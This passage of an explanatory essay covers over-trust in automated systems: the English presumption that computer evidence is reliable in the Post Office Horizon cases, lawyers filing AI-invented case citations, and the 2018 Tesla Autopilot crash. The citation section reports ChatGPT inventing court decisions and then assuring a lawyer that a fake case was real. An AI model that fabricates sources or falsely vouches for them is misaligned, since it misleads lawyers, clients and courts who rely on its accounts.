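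The presumption lets a court treat a computer as an authority on the facts, whatever the computer's record. If a defendant can show that the software may have malfunctioned, the burden of proof returns to the prosecution. But subpostmasters needed Fujitsu's error log to show this, and they often didn't know it existed. In a House of Lords debate in March 2026, Baroness Kidron asked how people could make their case without proper access to the system that had produced the evidence against them.

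The old rule might not have protected the subpostmasters, because the Post Office could have called a Fujitsu witness to say that Horizon was working, as it did in some trials anyway. When the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, it mainly criticised the Post Office's failures to investigate and disclose problems with Horizon. The presumption didn't cause those failures, but it made them more damaging.

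Reform has been slow. The Ministry of Justice collected evidence on the presumption between January and April 2025. In March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed abolishing it through an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill. Courts would have accepted computer evidence only if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was satisfied it was reliable. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records Lord Arbuthnot's impression that the minister preferred to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases. He also cited a letter in which the minister said that France, Germany and India require proof that such evidence is reliable or authentic, and pointed out that their criminal courts still functioned.

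Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment, and the bill became the *Victims and Courts Act 2026* in May. New rules may not be able to do what she proposed. In June the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee (2026) agreed that its rules could not determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because that is a matter for the common law. The presumption about computers is also part of the common law, so the committee may be able to make the presumption easier to challenge but not abolish it.

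The Ministry of Justice wants any reform to cover accounting systems like Horizon but not breathalyser readouts. If Mason is right about the presumption's origins, it would still apply to the kind of device it was meant for. Lord Beamish told the Lords that the first case involving Capture, the system some Post Office branches used before Horizon, was going to the Court of Appeal, and that the Post Office was opposing it.

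### Invented citations in court

In 2023 a judge in New York sanctioned two lawyers whose brief in *Mata v. Avianca* cited court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. He wrote, "A fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). Steven Schwartz, the lawyer who had used ChatGPT, told the court he hadn't realised it could invent cases.

Schwartz had evidence that something was wrong, since he couldn't find one of the decisions and the airline's lawyers reported that they couldn't find several. He asked ChatGPT whether the case was real, and ChatGPT said yes. This answer was almost worthless as evidence, because a system that invents a case is also likely to answer that the case is real. Searching a complete legal database would have been an independent check.

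Ignorance is a weaker excuse for relying on content that AI made up now that such cases are common. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on such content, along with a few in which AI use was only alleged. The database contained about 712 decisions in December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

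The problem may now be shrinking. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth, which was then a little over half finished. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better AI models and tools. Some of it may be due to a delay in finding cases. The database grew by about 1,620 between the two counts, but the 2026 figures add up to only 1,390, so more than 200 of the additions must have been older decisions. The counts for the latest quarters will probably rise too as more cases are found.

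Invented citations are more dangerous when people whom courts trust use them. In May 2026 the Supreme Court of Georgia ruled on *Payne v. State*, an appeal involving two invented cases and two misrepresented ones. Charlotin's entry for the case lists a prosecutor and a judge as the parties using AI. The court barred the prosecutor from appearing before it for six months, vacated the trial court's order and sent the case back.

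False citations can also seem credible because they come from a familiar product. In England, a senior crown prosecutor cited a case that didn't exist, and High Court judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory". *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026) quotes a *Guardian* report that the citation came from an AI response to an internet search. People who have used search engines for years may expect them to find documents rather than write them.

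UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article in which leading legal tools gave false or misleading answers 17% to 33% of the time. Lawyers may have more reason to trust these specialist research tools than general ones, and the products may have improved since the article. However, several of Charlotin's entries from April 2026 list LexisNexis or CoCounsel, two well-known legal products, as the tool involved.

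For lawyers, skipping the check is rarely worth the risk. Suppose that confirming a case exists takes five minutes, worth $25, and that the penalty for citing an invented case is $2,500, as it was in two of the April cases. Checking then saves money if more than 1% of citations are invented, or more than 2% if courts catch only half of the invented ones. The harm to the client and the court is a further reason to check. Hicks reports that most of the decisions involve people who represent themselves. In Charlotin's recent entries, these people often received only a warning, so they have less to lose personally from a false citation, and many can't afford a lawyer to check their work.

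The count can't show how often lawyers or litigants rely on AI too much. Even if courts caught every invented citation, 2,000 cases could come from 20,000 unchecked filings with an error rate of one in ten, or from 2 million with a rate of one in 1,000. Counts also depend on which cases they include. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports a search of published judgments that found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems. A barrister's list, Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), reached 100 in October, but it covers the whole UK and includes suspected cases. Charlotin doesn't think there are very many cases, all things considered.

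### A car that steered towards a barrier

In March 2018 a Tesla Model X was travelling on a motorway in Mountain View, California, with its Autopilot system controlling speed and steering. Where an exit lane split off, the car steered into the area between the lanes and hit a concrete barrier at about 70 miles per hour, killing the driver. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system, and Tesla instructed drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to take over.

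The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2020 that the driver had probably been distracted by a game on his phone. The car had detected no hands on the wheel in the six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named his overreliance on Autopilot as part of the probable cause, along with the limitations that led the system to steer the car out of its lane. It also blamed Tesla's ineffective monitoring of drivers' attention.

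Unlike the subpostmasters, the driver had the crucial evidence himself, having told his wife that Autopilot had steered towards the same barrier before. Nobody can know why this didn't lead him to watch the road there. He may have thought that a software update had fixed the problem, or he may have given more weight to the many miles Autopilot had driven well than to its failures in one place. As with the shopkeeper's questions about deductions and exports, a system's good average is little help to someone who knows that the next case is the kind it gets wrong.

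The driver may also have distrusted Autopilot at that spot but not noticed that he had reached it. The NTSB inferred overreliance from his behavior, and a driver absorbed in a game can rely on a car without having decided that it is safe.

After an earlier fatal crash involving Autopilot, the NTSB recommended in 2017 that six manufacturers find better ways to detect whether drivers were paying attention. By the time of the Mountain View report, five had replied but Tesla had not. Tesla's system judged attention by the force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel, which is a poor measure of whether someone is watching the road. If trust reduces checking, as the plant experiments suggest, drivers whose car lets them stop watching the road can miss errors that might have lowered their trust.

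A product's name can lead people to expect more than its instructions allow. In 2019 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, published a survey of about 2,000 drivers. The institute asked them about driver-assistance systems by name, without saying which company made them. For Autopilot, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with no more than 33% for any of the four other names. The survey is good evidence that a name affects what people expect of a system they may never have used, but weaker evidence about owners, who can draw on experience. A name is unlikely to have misled a driver who had already seen his car steer towards the barrier.

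### Crashes without a comparison

Crash investigations alone don't show how much inattention raises the risk of a crash, because they leave out inattentive drivers who got home safely. Suppose 8 out of 10 drivers who crashed had not been watching the road. If the figure was also 8 out of 10 among drivers who didn't crash, inattention made no difference to the risk. If it was only 2 out of 10, inattentive drivers were 16 times as likely to crash.

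Investigators also know that a crash followed, which can make a driver who looked away for six seconds seem reckless. Whether it was a mistake to trust the car depends on what the driver could have known beforehand. The Mountain View driver's remarks to his wife are valuable evidence because he made them before the crash. Most drivers leave no such record of their beliefs.

Manufacturers could estimate how much more often drivers crash when they take their hands off the wheel, because the sensors that recorded hand contact in the crashed cars also work in cars that never crash. They would still have to ask drivers what they believed about the system to find out whether misplaced trust led them to take their hands off.
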